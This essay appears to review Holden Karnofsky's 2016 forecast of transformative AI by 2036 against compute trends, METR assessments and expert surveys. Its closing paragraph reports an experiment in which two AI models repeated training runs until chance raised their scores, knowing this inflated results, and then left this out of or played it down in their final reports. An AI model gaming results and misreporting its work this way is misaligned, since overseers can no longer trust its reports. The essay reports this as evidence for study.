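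The result depends heavily on how fast the amount of computation a company can afford grows. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose a transformative model needs 10³⁰, or ten million times as many. The model arrives in 2041 if the effective amount a company can afford grows tenfold every three years, or in 2034 if it grows tenfold every two years. A forecaster can therefore be right about most of the argument and still get the date wrong by many years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reached roughly this conclusion, finding that most of the Bio Anchors report's disputed assumptions had held up but that its date was about twenty years too late.

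Karnofsky had never treated the date as precise. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report, which relied on the history of other ambitious technologies, gave a central estimate of about an 8 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036. This was slightly below Karnofsky's figure, but it was for a stricter standard of AI. In 2023 Davidson gave about even odds that it would take less than three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

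Joe Carlsmith studied the danger from advanced AI rather than when it would arrive. In his report on power-seeking AI, he split the argument for existential catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied them. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. Karnofsky had not given a figure for this risk in 2016.

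By 2022, Cotra had raised her estimate for 2036 to 35 percent. AI had advanced surprisingly fast, and she thought developers might be able to train a transformative model on short tasks, which would take less computation. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative. A lower bar is easier to meet even if AI hasn't improved, so only part of the increase supports Karnofsky's forecast. The studies came from his own organization, so they are not independent checks on his judgment.

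### Doing the work of scientists

Karnofsky's first test requires AI that can do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that transforms the world.

AI has come closest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reports that OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 and that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd, who scored his own forecasts as well as other people's, had given this kind of success a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

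Mathematicians can check a finished proof, and many can now do it by computer. Most research has no such test, and scientists also have to choose the question, design the experiments and decide whether the results mean anything.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested more of this process, covering the whole path from an idea to a working result. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a new way of improving a trained model. They compared the results with a method human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Two newer models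 also failed to match the human method, although they had probably seen the paper describing it during training. The experiment covered only one human invention.

The nonprofit evaluator METR found a similar weakness in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the tests useful. The *Technical primer* published on November 30 by the British government's AI Security Institute found that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

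AI that needs this much supervision may still speed up research enormously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was helping Anthropic build better AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

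Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explained why a doubling would be a large change. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year, raising the total from two units to four with the same growth in computing would require methods to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labor and experiments are equally important, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gave a very uncertain estimate of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

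Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, AI that makes scientists faster would not meet Karnofsky's test, which requires AI that could do their work without them.

### Doing most jobs

The second test is whether AI could do most of the world's 2016 jobs, or the work that earned more than half of the world's wages that year, for about what human workers cost.

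METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Newsroom America reported that the time horizon had doubled about every four months in METR's original results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that AI was still improving rapidly on those where a computer can check the answers.

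AI performance on tasks with checkable answers may be a poor guide to its performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff used AI. An extrapolation from benchmarks implied that the best models could complete 27-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. The equivalent estimate from internal data was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

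The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Naam acknowledged the objection that some of the tasks employees gave the models may have been impossible. If 15 percent were, a model would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Still, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

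The economy shows no sign yet that AI has passed this test. Todd found no large effects on output or employment by October 2026, and estimated that 5.7 percent of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. Karnofsky's test concerns what AI could do, so slow adoption does not prove that AI would fail it. But many employers would have noticed if software could already do half the world's paid work at the same cost.

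Farming, construction, factory work and care work also account for a large share of the world's jobs, and AI could not do them without capable robots. AI might meet the wage part of the test sooner, because office workers earn more on average.

### A technology built around AI

The third test is whether a technology built around AI, such as autonomous weapons, transforms the world. Todd reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected them to reach $90 billion about five months later. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world economy.

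The closest recent forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey's scale for AI's impact puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5 percent. These levels roughly match Karnofsky's looser definition, but the survey's deadline is four years later than his.

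Muehlhauser's 2019 explanation makes the forecast harder to judge, because it allows transformative AI to arrive before most of its effects do. If AI is already speeding up its own development in a way that nobody will stop, historians may eventually date the arrival of transformative AI to about now, but nobody can establish that in December 2026.

### The range of current forecasts

The same survey asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

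| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 80 percent chance by 2100; if so, 25 percent by 2039 and a median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 80 percent chance by 2100; if so, a median of 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |
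| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

Multiplying the experts' first two figures gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039. That is not far above Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, and it concerns a more demanding kind of AI.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates sharply earlier because of the Anthropic assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), extending recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for AI that could replace the best researchers, and a more detailed model gave February 2027. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

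Most of these methods depend on estimates about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the detailed model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would already be speeding up progress as much as the assessment implied. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly explain the difference. They may have underestimated AI's progress, or the new estimate of acceleration may be too high.

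Recent experience favors forecasters who expected fast technical progress. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The 95 percent range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the exact figure means little. The survey panel was also cautious, as its experts expected models to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

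Forecasters were more accurate about the economy, which most of them correctly expected to change little by now. The experts' later dates could therefore still be right if AI keeps improving much faster at tasks whose results can be checked than at ordinary work.

### What the result in 2036 will show

Karnofsky's forecast was about a single event, and one event is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. It can only be used to rank forecasters by how likely each said the result was.

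| Result by 2036 | 10 percent compared with 1 percent | 50 percent compared with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | Favors 10 percent by 10 to 1 | Favors 50 percent by 5 to 1 |
| It does not arrive | Favors 1 percent by 1.1 to 1 | Favors 10 percent by 1.8 to 1 |

If transformative AI arrives by 2036, Karnofsky will look much better than someone who dismissed the possibility, and worse than someone who gave it even odds. If it doesn't, the skeptic will look barely better than Karnofsky, because both expected that. Karnofsky's forecast is also hard to refute, and hard to give much credit for, because "at least 10 percent" covers 50 and 90 percent too.

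The progress so far is weaker evidence for the 2016 forecast than the arrival of transformative AI would be. Suppose the news since 2016 was 13.5 times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. A forecaster who started at 10 percent should now be at 60 percent, and one who started at 1 percent should be at 12 percent. But the news was only twice as likely under the first forecaster's starting view as under the second's.

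The decision to prioritize AI risk depended only on the chance being at least the forecast's lower limit, so a true chance of 50 percent would have made AI risk more urgent but wouldn't have changed the choice of cause.

### Other judgments from 2016

Karnofsky thought that deep learning and one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough for transformative AI. That view has held up well so far. He singled out unsupervised learning as a possibly very hard problem, and developers now train language models largely by having them predict the next word in unlabeled text. Todd names four sources of recent progress: this initial training, reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. All four build on deep learning. It is still unclear whether they will be enough for all of science or most jobs, and it is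 debatable which of them Karnofsky would have counted as breakthroughs.

He also expected some early technical research to be useful, including work on teaching systems what people value. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained programs using people's choices between pairs of behaviors, and developers later adapted the method to make chatbots helpful. This answers the objection that any work done so early would be irrelevant to later AI. But the work may not have reduced the danger, because more helpful chatbots also attracted more money to AI development.

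Karnofsky's opposition to early regulation is harder to judge. A law written in 2016 would have had to regulate systems that nobody knew how to build, and might have suited them poorly. But in preferring to wait, he assumed that governments would have time to act later. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and by their forecasts governments may have only months to arrange one. Waiting also left companies with a lot of control over what the public learns, as Anthropic's redactions show.

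Karnofsky's impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely was about a world with transformative AI, so the lack of a catastrophe by December 2026 is weak evidence for it. He had that impression because he expected people to take precautions, and some of those close to him later became less confident that people would. Moskovitz has said he was naive to assume early on that developers would isolate powerful systems. According to Open Philanthropy, Cotra argued in 2022 that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with the most straightforward methods. Karnofsky himself wrote an essay in 2023 on how people could stumble into an AI catastrophe.

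Small versions of the behavior he worried about have already appeared. In Owen and Bye's experiment, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their written reasoning shows they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Human reviewers found the problem only by checking the work themselves.
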